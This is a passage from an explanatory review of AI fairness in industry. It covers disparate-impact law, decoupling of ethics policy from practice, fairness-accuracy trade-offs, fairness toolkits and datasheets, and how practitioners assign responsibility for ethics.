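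The federal government is now abandoning the Guidelines. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that calls the Guidelines unconstitutional but acknowledges that they are "still in effect today". The Office of Personnel Management then removed them from the rules for federal hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, intends to rescind them too. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission's July timetable projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, though such dates often slip. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the commission has also stopped investigations based on disparate impact, another term for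 adverse impact.

Employers can still be sued for disparate impact. The Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Congress wrote this liability into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still rely on it, according to the National Law Review. The 0.8 threshold therefore remains a useful warning sign, but meeting it does not guarantee that a model is lawful.

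The legal dispute is partly about the same ethical choice. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every hiring process affects some protected group more than another, so liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers to account for automated hiring. She says its purpose is to establish whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. The worked example gives some support to both arguments. A team can correct a ratio simply by adding people from one group, but without a comparison between groups, nobody would have had a reason to look for the 70 qualified people the model missed.

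### Decoupling

A company can test its models for fairness and still release unfair ones. Organisational researchers use "decoupling" to mean a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended result. If the job-screening company promises fairness tests and nobody runs them, its practice doesn't match its policy. If the team runs the four-fifths test, records a pass and launches the model in the table, it has followed the policy, but the model still treats group B's qualified applicants much worse.

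Ali and colleagues take the idea from research on other kinds of organisation. In a classic example, a head teacher introduces a reform to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if they do, the school may play down measures of achievement that would show whether pupils had learned more.

Bromley and Powell, organisational theorists whose work Ali and colleagues apply, argued in 2012 that the gap between practice and result had become more common. Outsiders increasingly expect organisations to be transparent, and they see it as a moral failure when an organisation ignores its own policy. A company can avoid that criticism by carrying out the procedures it has promised. If the procedures don't work, critics can't easily show this where results are hard to measure. The company's own staff may not know either, so decoupling doesn't require bad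 faith.

Bromley and Powell also expected the gap to be more common where employees champion an outside cause and where an organisation faces conflicting demands. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics fits this description well. Fairness is hard to measure, ethics workers inside companies press for it, and the companies want both rapid innovation and public trust. Their interviews are consistent with the theory but do not test it, because Ali and colleagues did not compare companies where ethical results were easier to measure with companies where they were harder to measure.

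In a 2022 survey of people who audit algorithms, 80 per cent reported having made recommendations that were not implemented. An auditor needed only one such experience to be counted, so the figure is not the share of recommendations that companies ignore. It suggests that audits often end without all the changes the auditor wanted.

Decoupling is a reason to be cautious about the advice Dave received. Making fairness a headline metric would give product teams a reason to spend time on it, but if the company chose the four-fifths ratio, the team in the example would have no reason to do more.

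### Whether fairness makes models worse

Some product teams assumed that any attempt to make a model fairer would "degrade" it by reducing its accuracy or putting revenue targets at risk, so ethics workers had to spend time reassuring them. Dave, an ethics worker, often heard this worry but did not find that his team's suggestions made models worse in practice. He had a stake in that conclusion, but evidence from tests also supports it.

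In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani examined the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in several real policy settings, using adjustments made after training to reduce disparities. Healthcare IT News quotes their finding that fairness improved substantially in each setting "without sacrificing accuracy". The result held over time, with different levels of resources for the intervention, and for protected groups of different relative sizes.

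*Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?* (2021) also finds that, although trade-offs exist, engineers can frequently make a trained model fairer without losing accuracy. It describes the belief that fairness reduces accuracy as one of the main barriers to using fairness methods in real systems. If so, the belief does harm even where it is false, because teams that expect to lose accuracy may never test whether they would.

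If the most accurate possible model is unfair, any fairer model must be less accurate. But few teams have the most accurate possible model, and several models often perform about equally well, so a team may be able to choose a fairer one with little or no loss of accuracy. In the worked example, a team that found 40 more of group B's qualified applicants would improve both fairness and accuracy.

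A fairer model can also appear less accurate than it is. Suppose managers wrongly recorded 30 qualified people in group B as unqualified. A model that correctly selected all 30 would lose three percentage points of measured accuracy on the 1,000 applicants, even though its decisions had improved. A product team that saw only the accuracy figure would conclude that fairness work had made the model worse.

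Employers may not be able to copy the methods that worked in public policy. A common way to adjust a trained model is to set a different cut-off score for each group. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, so a US company would probably have to change its data, its target or the model itself. The public policy results also concern predictive models, so they are weaker evidence about systems that generate text or images.

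Fairness work takes time, even where it doesn't reduce accuracy. Ghani said in a statement reported in Healthcare IT News' *AI and the tradeoff between fairness and efficacy* that developers have to design systems deliberately to be fair and that "Off-the-shelf systems won't work." Delay is therefore a better argument for a product manager to raise against fairness work than a worse model.

### An experiment with incentives and data

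Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, used a randomised experiment to test how data, advice and rewards affect the models that engineers build. They gave about 400 machine-learning engineers the same task, which was to predict people's mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application. About 80 per cent of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. They had an average of 1.2 years' work experience. Another 60 were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years. (The paper gives the freelancers as 20 per cent of the sample, but 60 is only 15 per cent of 400.)

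The data came from an international survey of adult skills in which people had taken a standardised test, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a real score. Each engineer's program made predictions for 20,000 people who were not in its training data, producing 8.2 million predictions across all the programs. The researchers also had the programs score pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex, so any difference within a pair could only come from how the program treated men and women.

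The researchers assigned engineers at random to four conditions:

- Skewed data: the training sample conformed to stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. This was the control group.
- Representative data: the sample had no such selection problem.
- Skewed data and a reminder: engineers also received a short, non-technical note that algorithms can be biased.
- Skewed data, a reminder and guidance: engineers also received a jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

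Within each condition, the researchers varied the rewards. In the experiment's public registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) explain that students had a lower or higher accuracy threshold for passing, and could earn less or more extra credit for the same improvement. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses based on accuracy. Nobody earned a reward for fairness itself, but the people in the final test were representative of the population, so an engineer whose program underrated women would score lower.

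Biased predictions came mostly from biased training data. Engineers with representative data produced less biased programs, and about a third of the benefit came from the engineers working longer and responding more strongly to the incentives. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. This suggests that a company can't get the full benefit of better rewards while its engineers work with poor data.

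The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less erratic. It did little to reduce bias, the tendency to err in the same direction about the same group. Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most engineers did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. A company that sends its staff a technical guide without checking that they can use it might do better with a one-line reminder.

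The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased programs. However, two men's errors were more likely to coincide than a man's and a woman's, so averaging predictions across the sexes improved accuracy. This supports having mixed teams, but not expecting the women on them to remove bias by themselves.

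The experiment is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than an interview, but it left out most of what ethics workers complain about. Engineers worked alone, with no launch date and no product manager to persuade. The reward was also better designed than many companies' metrics, because it depended on a representative group of people. By contrast, a team that tests its model on the same skewed data it used for training may never notice that the model underrates women. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if a company based promotions on fairness.

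### The business case for ethics

Advocates of a business case for ethics argue that responsible AI work pays for itself through better products, fewer lawsuits and more loyal customers. In effect, they claim that the manager underestimates how much of the harm falls on the company, or that the fix itself brings in money.

The business case for ethics is sometimes sound. In an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, better data made programs both more accurate and less biased, so a company that paid for such data would get a better and fairer product. The company's motive also matters little to an applicant whom the improved model no longer overlooks. An ethics worker who refuses to mention money may achieve less for the people she wants to protect.

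Customer demand is a less reliable part of the argument because the people a model harms are often not the customers. Suppose the company sold its job-screening model to other employers, who would want good candidates and no lawsuits. The model in the worked example selects 385 qualified people from 1,000 applicants, so an employer with 100 vacancies could fill them all and might never notice the 70 qualified people the model missed in group B. Those 70 lose the chance of a job but have no contract with the seller to cancel. Demand would help them only if buyers asked for true positive rates by group, perhaps because they feared legal action or bad publicity.

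The main objection to the business case for ethics is that it supports only profitable ethical measures. Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf interviewed people responsible for ethics at many Silicon Valley companies. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) reports their finding that a faith in markets often led these employees to choose measures that did not affect profits. Some interviewees had become cynical because they felt that market success mattered more than ethics. Metcalf added that it was easier to argue for limiting a product's harmful effects than for changes that might benefit users. Moss pointed out that many of the most stubborn social problems come from products that work exactly as intended. In those cases, ethics workers can't present the harm as a product defect.

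This objection is convincing, but it only limits the business case and isn't a reason to abandon it. The business case can get a change made quickly when fairness is also profitable. But an ethics worker who has only ever talked about product quality will have little to say about harms that are unprofitable to fix, and her colleagues may reasonably conclude that those harms are not their concern.

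The business case can also weaken while the harm stays the same. Now that the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact, a US employer has less reason to fear federal action over a biased hiring model, although applicants can still sue. Suppose the job-screening company had expected to bear 45 per cent of the $500,000 harm, or $225,000, and federal inaction reduced its share to 20 per cent, or $100,000. The $200,000 delay would have been worthwhile before the change but a loss afterwards.

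## Missing tools, data and documentation

Engineers whose company rewards fairness work still need the means to do it. They can measure a model's accuracy in minutes because the company already has the software and test data and is used to checking. Few companies are as well prepared to test for harm. Researchers call whatever makes a task routine "infrastructure", including tools, data, documents, staff time and procedures.

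Good infrastructure can also make it easier to overlook where data came from. The computational notebooks that Berman studied do little by themselves, so engineers import code from public libraries and data from sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models. This often takes only a few lines of code, and they can then train and evaluate a model without finding out who collected the data or why.

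In 2019 there was little practical help with AI ethics. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) noted that more than 70 documents on the principles of AI ethics had appeared within three years, but very few gave technical explanations. It cited a survey in which 79 per cent of technology workers wanted practical resources for dealing with ethical questions.

Developers have since written many tools. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey, lists 41 open-source programs that test for fairness. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) found 62 public fairness projects, but developers were actively maintaining only 20 of them. A company that builds its tests on one of the other 42 may have to fix the software on its own.

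### What Fairlearn needs and what it calculates

Two of the best-known fairness toolkits are Fairlearn, from Microsoft, and AIF360, from IBM. To check the job-screening model with Fairlearn, the engineer needs a table with one row for each applicant:

| Applicant | Qualified, according to company records | Selected by the model | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | A |
| 2 | Yes | No | B |
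| 3 | No | No | A |
| 4 | No | Yes | B |

Fairlearn sorts the rows by group, calculates the measures she requests, and reports the difference or ratio between the groups. For the model described earlier, it would report a gap between groups A and B of 10 percentage points in selection rate and one of 20 points in true positive rate. She could do this in a spreadsheet, but the toolkit lets her repeat it for many measures, groups and versions of the model.

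Fairlearn can also help to correct a model. One method sets a separate cut-off score for each group after training. Another retrains the model repeatedly, changing the weight of each example, until the gap between the groups is small enough. With either method, the engineer has to choose which measure to equalise. Separate cut-offs are simpler, but US law bars employers from using them, and Fairlearn can't warn an employer about this because it has no information about who is using it or for what.

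The engineer must also decide which groups to compare and how large a gap matters, which is harder when a group is small. If only 20 of the qualified applicants are over 60, each wrong rejection lowers that group's true positive rate by five percentage points, so a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance.

### When the group column is missing

The engineer can't run this check without the last column of the table. A company may lack that column because applicants declined to answer, a law or policy restricts the data, or managers would rather not store anything so sensitive.

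Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed 267 practitioners for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018). Most published methods for testing fairness required knowing each person's sex or race, but many interviewees had this information only for whole regions or organisations, if at all. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 70 per cent said tools that worked without this information about individuals would be very or extremely useful.

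In the United States, for example, school policies and privacy law usually prevent companies that make educational software from collecting pupils' demographic data. Some teams tried to use figures for whole schools or regions but soon gave up for lack of time and staff. One interviewee pointed out that a school's demographics can be misleading anyway, because only its gifted pupils might use the product.

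Another option is to guess the missing demographic data. A data scientist who worked on automated hiring described a dataset that contained little more than names and internet addresses. The team built a program to estimate each person's sex and ethnicity from these, but it was unreliable and they decided not to use it.

Errors in this kind of estimate can make an unfair model look fair. Suppose a later version of the job-screening model selects 300 of the 600 applicants in group A and 150 of the 400 in group B. The selection rates are 50 and 37.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.75, which is below four fifths. Now suppose the engineer's estimator puts one in five members of each group into the other group, whether or not the model selected them.

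| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Really in group A | 480 | 120 |
| Really in group B | 80 | 320 |
| Total | 560 | 440 |
| Selected by the model | 270 | 180 |
| Measured selection rate | 48% | 41% |

The measured ratio is 0.85, so the model appears to pass. Random errors mix the two groups and make them look more alike than they are. If the estimator's error rate differed between selected and rejected applicants, it could also exaggerate the gap.

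Collecting real group data would be more accurate, but applicants have good reason to worry that the data could leak or that a manager could use it to discriminate. Researchers have proposed encryption that would restrict the data to fairness tests, but the practitioners whom Holstein and colleagues interviewed thought that persuading policymakers and others to trust such a system would be much of the difficulty. Veale and Binns, whose work Berman discusses, concluded that companies would need new institutional arrangements, not only better software, to apply fairness measures that depend on sensitive data.

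### Problems with the target and the labels

Even a complete table can mislead if the company chose the wrong thing to predict. Suppose the job-screening model predicts who will stay for three years, and women have tended to leave sooner because the company offers poor parental leave. The model could predict who will stay equally well for men and women and still select fewer women. Fairlearn would show the gap in selection rates, but not that the leave policy contributed to it.

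The labels can be wrong too. Suppose 250 people in group B are qualified, but managers have recorded only 200 of them as qualified. The model, which learned from similar records, selects 170 of those 200 and none of the other 50. In Fairlearn, the engineer would see a true positive rate of 85 per cent, the same as group A's, but the real rate is 170 out of 250, or 68 per cent.

Most of the teams Holstein and colleagues interviewed thought that changing their training data could improve fairness more than changing the model. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73 per cent said the team had collected more data. Academic researchers, by contrast, had mostly developed methods that treated the dataset as fixed.

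Collecting the right data can require knowledge that the team lacks. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring needed more high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the existing data, but didn't know how to find them without paying people to score every essay. Another team's image-captioning system often misidentified celebrities from certain countries. A developer said it was hard to add more pictures because nobody on the team knew what all of those celebrities looked like.

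A carefully designed test set can reveal problems before customers find them. The same developer's team discovered that its system often labelled female doctors as nurses, and traced the error to imbalances in the training data. But 51 per cent of the survey respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after releasing a system.

These interviewees were probably more committed than most practitioners, since the researchers sought out teams whose products had been in the news for unfairness. The study is therefore good evidence that commitment wasn't enough, though it is poor evidence of how much the average engineer cared at the time.

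Toolkits still give little help with data. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) points out that the toolkits AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas include only a few example datasets, and that datasets are often secondary in toolkits. It presents FairGround, a collection of annotated datasets meant to connect research on data with this software. FairGround should help researchers who compare fairness methods, but a company that wants to know whether its own managers' ratings are biased will still have to investigate them itself.

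### How engineers use and misuse toolkits

In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), Lee and Singh used a focus group, an interview and a survey to compare six toolkits with practitioners' needs. They found that the tools took a long time to learn and that engineers had little guidance on which one to adopt. Thirunahari's slides on the paper also list poor compatibility with other software and inadequate documentation among the flaws Lee and Singh found.

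Practitioners often didn't understand the measures either. The review by Deng and colleagues cites interview studies from 2021, 2022 and 2025 in which people who wanted to use toolkits could not explain important differences between fairness measures. One such difference is between comparing selection rates and comparing true positive rates, which gave very different impressions of the job-screening model. The problem was still appearing in 2025, which suggests that better access to the software did not solve it.

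In a 2022 study, also led by Deng, researchers watched industry practitioners learn and use toolkits while talking through what they were doing. Participants who considered sex a sensitive characteristic tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring it when they prepared the data. But a model can still learn from other details on a CV that can reveal an applicant's sex, such as a women's college or a long break from work. An engineer who deletes the sex column altogether also loses the means to check whether the model has done this.

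In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied whether toolkits change what engineers do. They recruited 30 practitioners with between two and 15 years' experience of machine learning. Eleven had already used Fairlearn and nine had used AIF360. Those new to toolkits discussed how they would develop a model, took a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then did a second task. The researchers could therefore compare newcomers before and after the tutorial, and compare them with experienced users.

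Toolkits made participants more aware of fairness measures and more likely to use them. They did not affect whether participants considered wider harms, such as offensive categories in a dataset, poor working conditions for the people who label data, or a system with a harmful purpose. Balayn and colleagues also found that toolkits could encourage a "checkbox culture", in which people apply the measures without thinking about their limits. According to the later review, many participants ran every available measure without understanding what it meant, and used the ones they picked to try to justify calling the model fair.

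This behaviour is a serious problem because fairness measures can disagree. An engineer who calculates ten of them will probably find at least one that makes her model look good. A team can guard against this by choosing its measure, and writing down why, before anyone sees the results.

The before-and-after comparison is better evidence of a toolkit's effect than most interviews, but the tasks had no real deadline or users. The participants were also unpaid volunteers, and many wanted to learn about harm from algorithms. Since even they often missed the limits of the measures, engineers with less interest in the subject are unlikely to do better. The researchers found that training, personal background and especially employers' incentives also affected how people used the toolkits, so redesigning the software would solve only part of the problem.

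### Wider adoption since 2023

Toolkits are now much more common in companies than they were in these early studies. Before 2022, many participants in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had never used, or even heard of, a toolkit until a researcher showed them one. In studies published since 2023, many participants were already using toolkits and adapting them to their own work. Practitioners praised toolkits for saving teams from writing everything from scratch. One study found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn the tools.

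Some of the apparent growth may be because recent studies include people who specialise in fairness. But the reports come from many research teams and are consistent with the rise in formal responsible AI jobs, so adoption has very probably increased.

More than 100 of the 161 papers report that tools, guidelines or policies for responsible AI are too abstract to apply to real development. A 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that organisations were struggling to apply guidelines published by large technology companies, mainly because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development.

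Most tools also focus on a model's outputs. Practitioners told researchers that toolkits gave them little help with exploring data or choosing which features of a person a model should use. Researchers have found few tools for making data labelling fair and transparent, although labelling is a major source of bias. A company could therefore have an excellent test for the finished job-screening model but no set way to check whether managers' ratings were suitable labels.

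There are gaps between industries and applications as well:

| Area | What practitioners need beyond a general toolkit |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | Tools that take account of clinical guidelines and rules on medical privacy |
| Finance | Definitions of discrimination that match lending law, and methods that work with limited group data |
| Journalism | Support for protecting editorial integrity and being open with readers |
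| Recommendation systems | Measures of whose content gets seen, and of how users' responses change later recommendations |
| Chatbots | Tests of whole conversations, including invented facts and emotional manipulation |

Holstein and colleagues found that teams had searched academic papers for fairness measures and often found none that suited their product. Most measures dealt with how something scarce, such as jobs or loans, is allocated. But a search engine or image-captioning system can do a different kind of harm by repeating a demeaning stereotype.

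Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed a new tool or process for a particular application, industry or stage of development. Most of the others that called for more specific tools did so in general terms. Part of the reason for the shortage is probably economic, since a tool for hospital triage takes about as much work to build and maintain as a general one but has far fewer potential users.

### Datasheets and model cards

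Documentation can help at stages that fairness toolkits miss. A datasheet records why someone created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, limits and test results, often with separate results for different groups. If the job-screening team had a datasheet for its past applications, an engineer could learn before training a model that the labels came from managers' ratings.

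Studies from before 2022 often found no documentation of this kind, or found piecemeal records that had little to do with fairness. More recent studies in the review by Deng and colleagues describe documentation as a more standard task, and at some companies doing it well now counts towards employees' performance targets. But teams disagree about who should write the documents, which soon go out of date because models change often.

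In her doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether datasheets change what engineers notice. She gave machine-learning engineers a problem to solve and an unfamiliar set of training data for facial recognition, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet, and they noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those who didn't.

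Boyd distinguishes between recognising an ethical issue, working out its details in a specific situation, and judging what to do about it. Engineers who had datasheets relied on them heavily when working out the details. For example, an engineer may recognise that photographs of faces raise privacy questions, but she needs to know how they were collected to tell whether the people pictured agreed to this use.

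Thinking aloud may have made the engineers more reflective than usual, but both groups did it, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. The main doubt is whether the result would hold at work. The engineers had a finished datasheet, whereas a company has to find someone to write one, keep it up to date, and make sure people read it. An engineer who notices a problem also needs the time and authority to act on it.

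Still, the contrast with the toolkit study is encouraging. Balayn and colleagues found that toolkits did not lead engineers to consider wider harms, while Boyd found that engineers with datasheets noticed more ethical issues. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they do not prove that datasheets are better. But a description of where data came from would plausibly lead engineers to ask more kinds of questions than a table of selection rates would.

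### Why generative AI makes testing harder

The job-screening model makes one decision about each applicant, which the company can compare with a label, but a generative model produces text or images that may have no single right answer. Suppose the company rents a language model to write a short summary of each CV for recruiters. The summaries might get every fact right but describe women as "supportive" and men as "ambitious". Someone has to turn the summaries into categories or scores before Fairlearn can compare them, and deciding how to do that takes most of the effort.

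As in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, the engineer could compare pairs that differ only in sex, by changing the name on each CV and having the model summarize both versions. But the same CV can produce a different summary each time, so she would need many summaries of each version. She would also have to repeat the test whenever anyone changed the model's instructions or the supplier updated the model.

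The engineer also has less information about a model she rents. The job-screening company may know little about the data its supplier used to train the model, and the supplier may never see the applicants' CVs. Deng and colleagues report that this kind of division makes it hard for anyone to see the whole system or say who is responsible. A supplier that wants to test its model for bias may need sensitive data that belong to another company.

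Practitioners in recent studies struggled to define a "fair output", because generative models can produce many different things and it is often unclear whom they affect. User researchers and policy staff in particular found these models harder to understand than earlier ones, even though evaluating them requires more kinds of expertise.

Some researchers are developing tools for this situation. The review singles out Farsight, which Wang and colleagues designed in 2024 with ten industry practitioners. It is for people who build prototypes by writing instructions, or prompts, for a language model. Farsight shows users news reports about AI incidents relevant to their prompt. Someone who wrote a prompt for rating CVs, for instance, might see reports that Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that was biased against women. Farsight also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the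 finished product, whom it could affect and how it could harm them. Users can edit these suggestions or add their own.

Wang and colleagues then tested Farsight with 42 people who build such prototypes. After using it, participants were better at identifying possible harms on their own. Farsight is useful partly because it helps people while they are still writing a prompt and can easily change the whole idea. But a list written by a language model may leave out harms that are rare or specific to one community, and users may assume it is complete. Identifying a harm at this stage also doesn't show how often it will happen, so the company would still have to test the finished product.

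Research from 2026 has begun to produce more specific tests, such as the work on CV screening described earlier. There are fewer studies of how companies use these tests, so it is not yet clear whether practitioners will find tests for generative AI easier to apply than the earlier toolkits.

### Researchers who work before a product exists

Fairness toolkits are of little use to researchers who develop a new technique years before anyone builds a product with it. These researchers may have no users, no group data and no decision to test. Their choice of what to work on can still affect who later benefits or suffers, for example if their method makes surveillance cheaper.

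Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas, and all had some experience with industry. The interviewees generally thought these consequences were important to consider but rarely considered them, mainly because they had no formal process or strategy for doing so and because academic life rewards fast progress and publication.

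To reduce biased answers, the interviewers began by explaining that the topic was relatively new to computer science. They also asked about habits in participants' labs and research communities, partly so that nobody would feel accused. Both steps probably made it easier for participants to admit to doing little. They came from universities with very high research activity, where the pressure to publish may be unusually strong.

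Most methods for anticipating harm are intended for product designers, who can use card sets, such as the Tarot Cards of Tech, that prompt them to imagine how a product might affect people, or write fiction about a future in which the product is common. Do and colleagues note that researchers have often assumed these methods work without testing them. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, required authors to write about their work's effects on society, and later replaced this requirement with a checklist that offers more guidance.

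Almost all of the 25 industry researchers described earlier had misunderstood what harm to society meant, so they would have needed help even to understand an impact assessment. The interviewers therefore designed an assessment template with the researchers.

The industry researchers who wanted product teams to take responsibility for harm have a point, because a technique can have many uses and a product team knows much more about whom its own use will affect. But product teams often consider harm only once they have a trained model, and by then they may depend on a technique whose limits only the researchers understand. If the researchers don't write those limits down, perhaps nobody will consider them.

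Calling a consequence "unintended" can also hide that someone could have foreseen it. Do and colleagues discuss Parvin and Pollock's argument that the term lets people avoid responsibility for predictable results. A researcher who can't list every future use of a face-recognition method can still predict that some governments will want to use it to identify protesters.

### Whether toolkits turn social questions into technical ones

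*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) argues that tools for AI ethics contain assumptions about what ethical work is and who should do it. The paper analysed 27 toolkits and found a mismatch between the work they called for and the help they gave. Toolkits might tell users to involve affected communities, for example, but offer little guidance on dealing with differences of power within a company. An engineer who completes the technical steps may conclude that she has dealt with ethics.

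Applicants rejected by the job-screening model might object to any automated judgement of their character, or want a person to hear their case. Neither complaint appears in a table of selection rates. If the company discusses fairness only through Fairlearn, it will hear from the engineers who can use the software but not from the applicants.

Defenders of toolkits can reply that engineers without tools do not usually spend the time on deeper reflection instead. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, only 20 per cent of the respondents who were asked said it was very or extremely accurate that their team ran automated fairness tests. Several interviewees wanted figures because colleagues would not otherwise accept that a problem existed, and one said that "it's really hard to fix things that you can't measure".

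The two sides disagree partly about whether toolkits crowd out other concerns. The study by Balayn and colleagues is the most direct evidence, and it gives each side only limited support. Participants considered wider harms no more and no less after learning to use a toolkit, and some treated the measures as boxes to tick. The strongest version of the objection therefore looks wrong, at least over a two-hour session, but a company that rewarded only the measurements might well push other questions aside over several years.

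A company has a strong case for using a toolkit as long as someone other than the engineer is responsible for questioning the model's target, labels and purpose. That person needs to be involved before the engineer opens Fairlearn and to have enough authority to change the project. Holstein and colleagues called for many new tools, but they also insisted that unfairness is a social as well as a technical problem, and that companies would have to improve their processes, policies and training at the same time.

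## How ethics comes to be seen as a personal matter

If nobody at a company has the job of questioning what its model predicts and why, the questioning depends on whoever happens to care. The phrase "personal endeavors", which Morales-Navarro and colleagues use for this, can refer to several different claims:

- Private conviction: ethics comes from a person's own values, so colleagues need not agree on it.
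- Individual responsibility: each employee has a duty to notice harm and prevent it.
- Personal risk: an employee who raises a concern has to bear the consequences, such as retaliation or burnout.

People can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a surgeon is individually responsible for each patient, but the medical profession decides much of what that responsibility involves. Conviction and responsibility are partly matters of belief, but the risk employees take depends on how their organisations treat them.

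### Ethics as a trait

Avnoon and colleagues give the clearest account of ethics as a private conviction. They studied how Israeli data scientists explained and justified their work, without judging whether the justifications were good. They call a recurring pattern of justification a "moral logic".

The same three researchers described these patterns more fully in an earlier conference paper, *Contextualizing AI Ethics in Time and Space* (Rivnai, Kotliar and Avnoon, 2021). They report that data scientists who saw ethics as personal treated it as a trait that someone either has or lacks, whatever their surroundings. On this view, a company can get ethical models only by hiring ethical people, and ethics training would achieve little. It also follows that an engineer who objects to a model is only expressing her character, so her colleagues have no particular reason to change their minds.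 The researchers argue that seeing ethics this way puts a heavy burden on individuals and makes it hard for them to organise against an algorithm they consider unethical.

Other data scientists saw ethics as a hindrance to progress. They thought their main duty was to promote new technology despite its possible effects on society, and they associated ethical codes with regulation and bureaucracy. In the remaining logic, ethics is a commodity, and a value such as privacy becomes realistic only when someone founds a company to protect it. Each logic gives data scientists a reason to do without common rules, which they see as pointless, harmful or better left to the market.

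Part of the explanation may be specific to Israel. Besides the culture of engineering, Rivnai and colleagues point to Israelis' general disregard for privacy, the links between the country's technology industry and its military, and technology workers' long avoidance of unions. They also note similar findings from other countries. Interviews in one country can't show how much each influence matters. If weak unions are a large part of the cause, for instance, an ethics course is unlikely to do much to change the attitude.

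### Critical awakenings

Some technical people come to criticise their field through their own experience. *Critical Technical Awakenings* (Malik and Malik, 2021) examines writings in which computer scientists describe "waking up" from a narrow technical approach and seeing their earlier efforts at social change differently. It begins with a 1997 essay by Philip Agre, an AI researcher who called for a "critical technical practice", meaning technical work whose practitioners also question its assumptions.

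An awakening changes what a person notices. The engineer on the job-screening project might spend months trying to make the model fairer to women, then realise that women had left the company because of its poor parental leave. She would now see a different problem, but the project would be unchanged, and her insight could be lost if she left.

Morales-Navarro and colleagues cite these awakenings as individual efforts to resist the industry's faith in technical solutions. That fairly describes how they start, but publishing an account of one is also an attempt to reach other people. Agre's essay was still prompting discussion 24 years later.

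Essays like these show that personal experience can lead to social criticism, but not that it usually happens this way. People who never changed their minds have no awakening to write about, and someone who changed gradually, perhaps through a course or a colleague's arguments, may not think of the change as an awakening.

### Passing responsibility to someone else

In other interview studies, practitioners often say that someone else is responsible for the effects of the practitioners' work, which suggests that not everyone in AI sees ethics as a personal duty.

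Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people in Australia, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities. They left "ethics" undefined so that participants would use their own ideas of it. All 21 participants said ethics was a critical part of their work, and they knew about well-known failures such as a fatal accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Yet the participants divided responsibility for ethics among many others, which Orr and Davis call "ethical dispersion".

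Participants said that more powerful people had set the limits before the participants began their work. One public-sector practitioner said that an organisation first asks of any use of data, "is this legal?", and that ethics is too nebulous to compete with that question. A private-sector practitioner relied on the employer's values and called the company highly ethical, but said of its motto, "I can't remember what all the acronyms stand for". Others deferred to clients, a term Orr and Davis also use for senior executives and research funders.

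Participants placed responsibility on users and on the machines themselves. One compared a technology provider to someone who makes guns for a living and doesn't decide how the buyer uses them. Another imagined that a team whose medical system had killed a patient might say in its defense that it had carried out a safety analysis, that the system was very complicated, and that accidents happen.

Organisations also pass responsibility for ethics to others. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 publications on ethics in organisations that use or develop AI. Most of the publications put little emphasis on the organisations' own responsibility and treated ethics as a job for governments. Practitioners may therefore leave ethics to an employer who is waiting for governments to legislate.

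The practitioners in Australia did keep some responsibility themselves. One said someone always told them "what to do, not how to do it". Another said accountability never came up in conversations with clients, because clients didn't know enough about the technology to ask. Practitioners therefore made many decisions alone, and some worried about those decisions. The public-sector practitioner who put legality first also said that designers often make trade-offs based on their own experience, without understanding what those trade-offs mean for other people.

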